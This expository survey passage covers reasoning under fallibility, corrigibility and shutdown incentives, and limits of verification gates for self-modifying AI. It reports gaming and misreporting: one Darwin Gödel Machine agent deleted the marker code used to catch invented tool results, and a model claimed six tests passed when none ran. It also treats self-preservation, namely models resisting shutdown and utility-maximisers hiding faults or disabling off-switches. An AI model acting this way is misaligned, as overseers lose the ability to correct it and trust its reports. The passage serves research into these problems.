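A mistake that gets past every check may still come to light later, perhaps because a person or another program points it out. The reasoner then needs a way to withdraw its conclusion. One approach is *radical probabilism*, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and which Demski defended in a dialogue in 2020. It treats no evidence as certain. A conventional Bayesian who observes E gives E probability 1 from then on. Jeffrey allows experience to move the probability of E to some value q below 1, and a hypothesis H can then change accordingly:

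new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

This has the same form as the flawed-argument formula, with E in place of "the argument is sound".

Suppose a reasoner gives "91 is prime" a probability of 88%, then divides by 7 and gets 13. It knows that its test for primes gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, whether the number is prime or composite. Its probability should fall to

(0.88 × 0.05) / (0.88 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.95) ≈ 0.28.

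A second, independent test with the same result lowers the probability to about 2%. If the reasoner later discovers that the second test only copied the first result from memory, it can raise the probability back to 28%, which it could not do if it had lowered the probability to 0.

A conventional Bayesian can do this calculation too, by being certain only of "my test gave the result 7 × 13" and not of what that implies. The conventional Bayesian in Demski's dialogue raises this objection, and adds that engineers should handle hardware faults at a lower level, by running each computation on separate machines, so that the main system does not have to reason about them. The character representing Jeffrey replies that this error-checking is then part of the reasoning system, and that it might work better if the system attached a degree of confidence to each computation and repeated those for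 which extra confidence mattered most. He concedes that any system still needs some point at which it turns its inputs into evidence.

A logical inductor built this way could treat a theorem from its prover as strong evidence instead of a settled fact. Two contradictory theorems would no longer rule out every plausible world. But the existing theorems about logical inductors assume that the prover's output is settled, so they would not automatically apply. Radical probabilism also does not protect against a bug in the updating code.

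Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a way to make revisable estimates from arguments that fall short of proof. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that Christiano founded. Their starting point is a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If nothing is known about how A and B are related, assume for now that they are independent and estimate

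P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For example, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2, or about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with smaller corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 6,900. The actual number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because the estimate uses 1/ln N for every number, although smaller numbers are more often prime.

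A new argument can also overturn an estimate. The same method predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Then someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility of a revision like this. The method can still revise a probability of 1 because it recalculates the estimate from all the arguments instead of updating the previous number, so it avoids the permanence that Yudkowsky objected to.

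They call a program that does this a *heuristic estimator*. A proof checker receives a statement and a supposed proof, and answers "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator receives a statement and any number of arguments about it, and always gives a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want its estimates to meet several conditions:

- The estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates.
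- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 can keep the estimate from falling below 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant or repeated arguments make no difference, and neither does the order of the arguments.
- Two quantities count as independent until some argument connects them.

One simple method breaks the first condition by estimating each quantity as the midpoint between its proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The method gives each of the four combinations a probability of ½. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

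In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their conditions. Even a good estimator could become less accurate after receiving a valid argument. If two considerations nearly cancel out, learning only one moves the estimate away from the truth. The conditions address structure that the estimator has overlooked, not execution errors. An estimator that wrongly accepted an invalid proof of a false bound would keep its estimate within that bound, and further arguments might not correct it.

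Neyman proposed a more specific test of the underlying idea in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never turn two different inputs into the same output. In a random circuit, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. A typical circuit therefore has about 2ⁿ inputs that do this, and a random circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. Neyman conjectured that every circuit with none has a reasonably short explanation that one fast program can check, and that for 99% of random circuits the program accepts no explanation. If the conjecture is false, some striking patterns may have no explanation that a heuristic estimator could use.

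## Whether MIRI's work assumes an infallible reasoner

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that well-known warnings from MIRI and others depend on the assumption that a machine would never question its own conclusions. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks no superintelligent system could operate under it. If he is right, an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also notice that its plan was a mistake, and stop.

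### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore, then at Wells College, was attacking several thought experiments. In one, which Luke Muehlhauser described on a MIRI web page, a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The psychologist Gary Marcus described a version in which the AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, from Yudkowsky, an AI that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

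The argument against them has four premises:

1. The scenarios concern a particular kind of machine, which Loosemore calls "Canonical Logical AI". It stores knowledge as statements with degrees of truth, derives new statements by fixed rules, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.
2. People who describe the scenarios assume the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machine may conclude only that something is 90% likely, but once it has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it consider that its own reasoning went wrong.
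3. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible.
4. A machine that knows this and still behaves as if it were infallible contains a contradiction that no coherent, intelligent system could tolerate.

Loosemore concludes that the scenarios are extremely implausible. He even expects that such a machine would spot the contradiction and redesign itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, in which a great many weak constraints together determine each decision, as he thinks they do in people. One badly written goal therefore cannot control the system's decisions.

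He supports the third premise by listing facts that the machine would know about itself. Its abstract concepts do not always have clear boundaries, and new information can overturn its earlier beliefs. Its probabilities contain errors. Its engineers may change its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects on long arguments. It also has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on exactly where it stopped.

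For the second premise, Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that a design error led to the dopamine plan. He argues that the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. He also cites a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, which compares a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power to reshape the world and is literal, recognising only precise specifications of rules and values. He reads this description of the genie's literalness as a clear statement of the doctrine.

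In a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, Loosemore cited as further evidence a workshop conversation with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued in 2008 that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Loosemore reported that Omohundro accepted "without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI he was describing.

The longer version of the essay that opened this discussion adds an argument based on the machine's history. If the machine ignores an inconvenient truth about the dopamine plan, it has probably been ignoring others all along, and it is then hard to explain how it learned enough to become superintelligent.

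### An AI that understands and does not care

Furcas, a commenter in the discussion, agreed that the doctrine was "completely crazy" but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. In Furcas's account of their view, the AI understands the protests and revises its beliefs, learning that its makers now regard the goal "make humans happy" as a mistake. It goes ahead anyway because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its makers want.

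The earlier program that is scored on the length of its list of primes works the same way. Telling it that its programmer wanted only primes gives it a true belief about the programmer but doesn't change its behaviour, because its score doesn't depend on what the programmer wanted. Evidence that printing 91 would shorten the list would change its behaviour at once, because that evidence bears on its goal.

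Another commenter suggested that the real assumption was an infallible *goal*. An AI with the goal "do whatever your programmers tell you will make humans happy" could discover that it had misunderstood the programmers and change its plans. But no argument would persuade it to listen to all of humanity instead, because its goal gives it no reason to.

Loosemore answered that he had invented the doctrine only as a short name for the behaviour in the scenarios. In his example, a gardening AI has the goal of picking strawberries, and its planner chooses to use a flamethrower. The AI knows that it will deliver charcoal to the kitchen and that bad programming produced the plan, and it hears the people in the kitchen protesting. If it still goes ahead, it acts as though it believed its planner was always right.

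This charge differs from the one in his paper, where the machine cannot consider that its reasoning has failed. The gardener knows that something has failed but cannot stop. The example also depends on the AI's exact goal. If the goal is to deliver strawberries that people can eat, the flamethrower fails by the AI's own standard, and a competent planner would reject it. If the goal is only to get the strawberries off the plants, burning them works, and the AI has made no reasoning error.

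Other commenters objected that only some AI designs have a fixed goal. For example, an engineer could build a system that goes into a safe mode when its plan clashes with everything it knows about what people wanted. Others replied that some part of the program must determine what counts as a clash and how to respond. That part runs as written, even if its programmers wrote it badly, so it is the system's real goal. Critics thought this stretched the word "goal" too far, since nobody says that a program that crashes because of its code had the goal of crashing.

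Yudkowsky had himself considered adding code that compares the AI's goal with what its programmers say they intended, and thought it an extremely good idea. But he warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might alter their brains to achieve this. Loosemore asks why the AI would do that without asking them, if it is supposed to consult them before acting. He is right that such a rule is possible. But it protects the programmers' brains only if the AI counts altering them as an action that needs permission, which again depends on how somebody wrote the rule.

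### Which premises hold up

The third premise is sound. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty starts from much the same facts, and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that no one should be completely certain even about arithmetic.

The second premise rests on confusing certainty about a conclusion with commitment to a goal. The Golem Genie is literal about rules and values, which is evidence that Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a fixed goal, but not that they assumed unshakeable conclusions. Omohundro's remark is weak support because the only account of it comes from Loosemore, who used the same label for two different ideas, so Omohundro may have agreed only that his agents pursue the goals they have.

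The fourth premise fails because an agent can know that it makes mistakes and still act on its best estimate. A doctor who knows that 5% of her diagnoses are wrong still has to treat her patients. Her doubts may lead her to get a second opinion, because she wants the patient to recover. A machine that wants only to raise happiness might also get second opinions, but they would be about which drug raises happiness most.

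Loosemore's argument from the machine's history counts against a machine that misunderstands everything, because such a machine would never become very capable. But the argument gives no reason to doubt that a machine could understand people well and still pursue something else.

The first premise is still partly right. Loosemore expected successful AI to have more in common with neural networks than with Canonical Logical AI, and today's most capable systems do. Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model as a separate line of code. But the behaviour that worried Omohundro can still appear. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of an AI's activity into shutdown tests, cites a paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish showing that incomplete tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown. So a design without an explicit goal does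 not guarantee safety, but it doesn't follow that every superintelligence would behave like the genie.

### What the technical work assumes

MIRI's theorems are a better test of the charge than its thought experiments. Löb's theorem implies that a machine that took its own soundness as an axiom would be inconsistent. So Loosemore's contradiction is real for this version of the doctrine, and MIRI's work on self-trust began from that contradiction.

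But an agent that cannot claim to be infallible may still fail to account for its own errors. The three main approaches treat the five kinds of failure very differently.

| Kind of failure | Proof-based agents | Logical inductors | Expected-utility tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences not yet deduced | Modelled: the agent waits for a proof before it acts. | Modelled: each statement has a probability before its proof arrives. | Modelled in part: the agent need not know its later choice, but must know what that choice is worth. |
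| Badly calibrated probabilities | Not addressed: trust rests on proofs. | Modelled: calibration improves in the long run, with no deadline. | Assumed away: the agent relies on its starting probabilities. |
| False or inconsistent axioms | Assumed away: the guarantees depend on axioms that somebody has to trust. | Assumed away: whatever the deductive process supplies counts as settled. | Not addressed: the theorem takes the probabilities as given. |
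| Execution errors | Assumed away: the successor accepts only valid proofs. | Modelled in part: the prices can recover from a finite number of bad days. | Assumed away: the agent is certain that it will follow its own rule. |
| Wrongly specified goals | Not addressed: successors inherit the goal. | Not addressed: an inductor has no goals. | Not addressed: successors inherit the goal. |

The last column describes the main theorem of Demski and colleagues. A simpler expected-utility calculation can include the chance that a later self will make a mistake, and the later note on tiling allows for small errors. Both need a good estimate of how large the errors are.

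Loosemore's complaint has some merit for axioms and execution errors, but he misplaces the assumption. The theorems about a proof-based agent assume that its program runs as written, although the agent itself does not believe that its hardware is perfect. The theorems don't show whether a machine that made such an error would insist that it was right, nor do they ensure that it would notice the error.

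Success at tiling can worsen the problem of a wrongly specified goal. If the program that earns points for a long list could build successors with perfect reliability, every one of them would print 91. MIRI needed a separate line of work on how people could correct such a system.

### Reasoning as if one may be flawed

In their agenda's discussion of corrigibility, Soares and Fallenstein ask for agents that reason as if they are "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways". They add that people cannot safely delegate this problem to a highly intelligent machine with incentives to deceive them, because it might give them a flawed solution.

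*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what such an agent should do. It should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should repair it or tell someone. When it modifies itself or builds new agents, it should preserve people's ability to correct it.

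An ordinary expected-utility agent has reasons to resist correction. Suppose it maximises U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different utility function, U\*. It judges the proposed correction by U, and a future in which it pursues U\* is usually worse by that standard. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could fix it.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising deception as a remedy, because the agent would still gain from misleading people and so would look for ways of doing it that fall outside the definition of "deception". They argue that even if the search found nothing, the programmers would have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer an agent that has no incentive to deceive to begin with, ideally one that "somehow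 understands that it may be flawed", but they admit they are not even close to formalising this.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

They turn instead to a much smaller problem. An agent takes an action a, then learns whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, then takes a final action. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, Uₙ, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, Uₛ. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

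1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent this;
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it;
4. builds successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise maximises Uₙ.

The obvious combination uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. The result then depends on how many points the agent gets for shutting down. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. For 1 point, the agent can hide a fault and cut that chance to 10%. If shutting down is worth nothing, behaving normally has an expected value of 5, while hiding the fault has

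0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1,

so the agent hides the fault. If shutting down is worth 20, behaving normally has an expected value of 15. But if the agent can spend 1 point on alarming its programmers, and so raise the chance of a press to 90%, it can expect

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

The agent now has a reason to do something frightening. At least one of the two tricks benefits it unless shutting down is worth about 10 points, and that figure changes whenever the agent's prospects do. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown.

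*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong devised, adjusts the figure automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a].

The first term adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Whatever the agent does first, its expected score is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not accept even a tiny loss in Uₙ to change the chance of a press. Since f does not depend on the final action, an agent that sees the button pressed still chooses the action that scores best under Uₛ, and so shuts down.

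This meets the first condition but completely fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button lowers Uₙ by 0.01 points. If they ignore it, a press will lower Uₛ by 1,000 points, but f adds the 1,000 back, so the agent avoids the 0.01 loss and leaves the machines without an off switch. It would treat its own code the same way. An off switch gives little protection in a system that rewrites itself if the first small optimisation can remove it. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, which leads it to take bad gambles.

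The second and third conditions fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it simply watches, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so

E[Uₙ | no press, build the arm] = 10.

The agent builds the arm to press the button after bad news, as though this could prevent the bad news. It would also remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

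Soares and colleagues think a better treatment of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem, but they expect the problem with successors to be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. It is also unclear what shutting down means. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its machines at once, but dismantling the building safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

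Even where indifference works, it does not make the agent reason as if it may be flawed. Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will. Its makers can stop it by pressing the button, but the agent never treats their wish to do so as evidence that something is wrong with its goal.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about the goal seems to offer a more natural reason to accept correction. In the *Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI will accept shutdown if it wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise. It can act, switch itself off for 0, or let the human decide, knowing that the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth

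0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5.

At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5, so the AI defers. Above p = 0.95, acting is worth more, so the AI overrules the human.

If p is accurate, this is reasonable, because the AI now knows better than the human does. But p can be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove the AI's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the example above, a model that left out the main way the plan could do harm might give p = 0.99 when the true figure was 0.4, and the AI would ignore the off switch when people needed it. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module.

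*Problem of fully updated deference* generalizes the objection. The makers would like the AI to let them shut it down on the grounds that they know something about its ideal target that it does not. But the AI does even better by observing them to learn the target. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it started with a wrong idea of how to learn the target, more observation will not correct that idea.

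Soares and colleagues gave an example in 2015 that is close to Loosemore's nanny. An AI must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but does not know what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to control it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The AI would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. It listens to people to learn what satisfies them, but it is not uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right target. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a popular account of the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, describes an AI that is uncertain only about which colour of paperclips people want the universe to contain.

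The forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* argues that this objection should carry little weight against utility uncertainty, though it allows that the approach may have other serious difficulties. In a comment on the post, Christiano attributes the disagreement to what people hoped to gain from the approach. Uncertainty does not by itself keep an AI correctable after it has taken in all the evidence, so its designers still need a value-learning method that eventually gives the right answer. Many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubted that they could find such a method.

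### Newer proposals

Two papers from 2025 aim to go further. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to convert any goal into a corrigible one. The resulting goal meets the first three of the 2015 conditions and the last, and an extension deals with successors. Unlike the *Off-Switch Game*, the method does not require an AI that already tries to do what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* also criticises a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose agents compare only histories of the same length and so will not give anything up to postpone shutdown. Its objections are that this can reduce performance, and that such agents treat a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

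*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from performance by giving its agents several safety terms that rank above the reward for the task. It proves that the higher terms still dominate when the agent's calculations are only approximate. Suppose that disabling the off switch loses the agent 100 points and the whole task can earn at most 10. Misjudging each option by up to 20 points would not make disabling the switch look worthwhile. The proof allows for errors of limited size in estimating the terms, but if a programmer defined "disabling the off switch" too narrowly, the agent could still get round the definition. Soares and colleagues made the same objection to penalties.

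*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the conditions themselves. It asks for agents that respond properly to shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since the right response may depend on the situation. It also drops the requirement that an agent never cause such a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down. This suits a reasoner that can discover its own mistakes. An AI that found its proof checker accepting a false theorem ought to be able to ask its makers to stop it, but the third condition of 2015, read strictly, gives it no incentive to do so. It is difficult to reward such a warning without also rewarding an AI that creates the danger in order to report it.

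## Proofs, tests and self-checking in systems that modify themselves

When a system changes its own code many times a day, its developers cannot review every change, so an automatic check has to accept or reject most of them. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that accepts only changes accompanied by a proof. More recent self-modifying systems rely on tests instead.

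### The Gödel machine

The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. It looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof of the *target theorem*:

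utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of carrying on unchanged.

Once it has both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current program, it can go on searching for better rewrites, so the proof must also show that waiting for one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls a change that meets this condition globally optimal. Suppose the first program begins with a long calculation that yields no reward, while pressing a lever yields a reward every time. A short proof then shows that the machine should skip the calculation and press the lever. If nothing yields more reward than pressing it forever, the machine may even delete its proof searcher to press faster.

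The optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which isn't enough because consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If they include the false claim that pressing the lever brings reward, the machine can validly prove that it should press the lever for its whole lifetime.

Löb's theorem also prevents the machine from proving in general that whatever a rewritten proof searcher proves will be true. Some improvements don't need such a guarantee. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time it takes. Schmidhuber also points out that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to treat each theorem as true only with some probability. He calls this extension straightforward but does not work out how such a machine would check its proofs.

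Finding the proofs is the main practical difficulty. The original searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time, so the search can take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how a company trained the language model inside it, and nobody has axioms that describe how that training affects the agent.

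Each agent in their system is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The language model never changes. The agents rewrite only the surrounding code, in rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
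3. The system discards the new agent if it does not run or can no longer edit code.
4. Otherwise the new agent joins the archive with a score from coding tasks. It attempts ten tasks at first, and up to 200 if it looks promising.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors were such agents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have blocked that lineage.

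After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Much of this improvement carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection.

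Still, the scores the system used to select agents exaggerated the gains. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks in the selection test, but only 30.7% of the full set. With only 50 tasks, luck can easily move a score by six or seven points, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that invented tool results less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, with invented results, and in one case reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers' code added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model was imitating a tool's use. One agent, from a line that had tried methods such as deleting the imaginary results, scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2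 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the test no longer detected them.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because agents gamed the functions more often when they could read them. But the markers came from code that the agents could edit, so each agent produced the evidence used to score it.

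In this design, the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems that leave less fixed, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can also edit the procedure that generates modifications. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, mention a "Red Queen" version whose evaluators evolve along with the agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, instead changes the measure of success to take into account how well an agent's descendants do.

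### A program that does the opposite of what the gate expects

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, no fully automatic gate can avoid mistakes altogether. They treat each agent as a program whose true performance score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate V receives the current program p and a candidate q, and always finishes with V(p, q) = 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Ideally, it would accept every improvement and nothing else.

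Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that first works out what the gate will decide about q itself, then does the opposite of what that decision calls for:

- if V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0;
- if V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

To do this, q needs access to its own code. Such a program exists by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which states that any computable way of turning programs into other programs leaves at least one program's behavior unchanged. Here the transformation turns a program e into one that runs V(p, e) and outputs 0 if the answer is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject". The program q is one whose behavior this transformation leaves unchanged.

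If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no better than p, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. The gate always finishes, so it must make one of these mistakes.

Panigrahy and Sharan used the same trick for their program G. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result from 1953. They also rule out several ways around their theorem. For example, having the gate pick a single improvement from a list, without judging every candidate, fails because the list can contain a program that scores 1 only if the gate does not pick it.

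Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. Suppose a randomised gate gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time for any pair of programs. Another program could calculate the gate's exact chance of acceptance by going through every possible sequence of tosses, and accept whenever that chance is at least one half. That program would be a gate that never makes a mistake and uses no coins, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists, and an agent that sees enough of the gate's decisions can learn to predict them.

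The theorem rules out a gate that never errs in either direction, but a gate can still be safe by erring towards caution. If it rejects q, it loses only one improvement. A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, can avoid bad changes if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that q is better than p, it has to prove that p never outputs 1, and some programs run for ever without any proof that they do.

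Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person. That leaves room for human oversight, but it gives no reason to think a person would judge q correctly.

### Tests with a time limit

Real gates set time limits, which restore part of the guarantee. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, each generated within a time limit. The gate can run every candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the current program. It then accepts only improvements in the timed score, and it finds one whenever the candidates include one.

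The contrary program q is no longer a problem. It would have to run the gate inside itself to compute the gate's decision, but the gate's test takes longer than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

But the guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which every change raises that score and lowers the true one. With 100 tasks, the starting program gets everything right but always answers just after the time limit. Each change makes one slow answer fast enough and another one wrong:

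| Changes accepted | Right, in time | Right, too late | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No program in this example consults the gate or tries to fool it. The example is artificial, since few developers would start with a system that fails every test. But any benchmark leaves something out, and a change can raise the score while making the system worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

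Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would then let the system go back to the earlier version. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system learns when the longer tests will happen.

### Error-prone classifiers and sound verifiers

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies how small error rates add up over a long series of changes. At step n, the gate that screens changes accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability tₙ. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays limited, and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

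One kind of gate is a classifier, which judges changes by features that safe and unsafe changes share. If no combination of features occurs only in safe changes, and the two distributions are not too different, then

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate keeps its risk finite by lowering δₙ in proportion to 1/n², and β is 0.75. Then tₙ can be at most proportional to 1/n^1.5, which also has a finite sum. The gate has to become so strict that it eventually accepts almost nothing.

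For a fixed number of changes, the limit can be calculated with bell curves. Suppose a classifier gives each change a safety score, and the average score of safe changes is one standard deviation above that of unsafe ones. Suppose also that over a million changes, the gate must accept no more than one unsafe change on average, even if all million are unsafe. Its threshold must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high. A verifier that accepted half the safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000 in a million safe changes.

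The figure of 87 depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 1% of the proposed changes were unsafe, the gate could accept about 3,200 safe ones while letting through one bad change on average. If the two averages were three standard deviations apart, the original allowance would permit about 40,000 safe changes. Scrivens notes that classifiers can in principle meet both conditions if the permitted risk falls slowly enough, though the number of good changes they accept still grows far more slowly than a verifier's. The theorems concern continuous parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so they may not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits source code.

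A *sound* verifier accepts only safe changes. Scrivens's example starts from a version already shown to be safe. Suppose this version keeps a robot at least 2 metres from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and changing its parameters by one unit never moves the robot's path by more than 0.5 metres. Any change of less than 2/0.5 = 4 units is then safe in those scenarios. The verifier accepts these changes and rejects all others.

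This verifier also judges changes by a feature, their distance from the safe version. The theorem doesn't apply to it because all changes at distances below 4 units are safe, which violates the assumption about overlap. A classifier that used the same feature could do just as well, so the important difference is whether the gate has information that rules out harm for some changes. In this example, somebody had to supply that information by providing a safe starting point and a reliable bound on the robot's path. The system would need a new starting point to move more than 4 units away.

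The bound is hard to get for a large model. Scrivens tried the method on 147,456 adjustable parameters in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 changes inside the accepted region passed. But Scrivens estimated the bound from random samples, and has proved a bound only for up to 17,408 parameters. The estimate also implied a radius of about 97 units, but the test capped the radius at 2.53, so the test did not show that the larger region was safe.

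### Modifications that carry proofs

With software, the information can come as a proof attached to each change. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues that this has become practical because proof checkers have improved and language models can now write both the change and the proof. Her design consists of the system to be modified, a proposer that may be a person, a language model or a search program, and a small trusted gate, which is the only part that has to be reliable.

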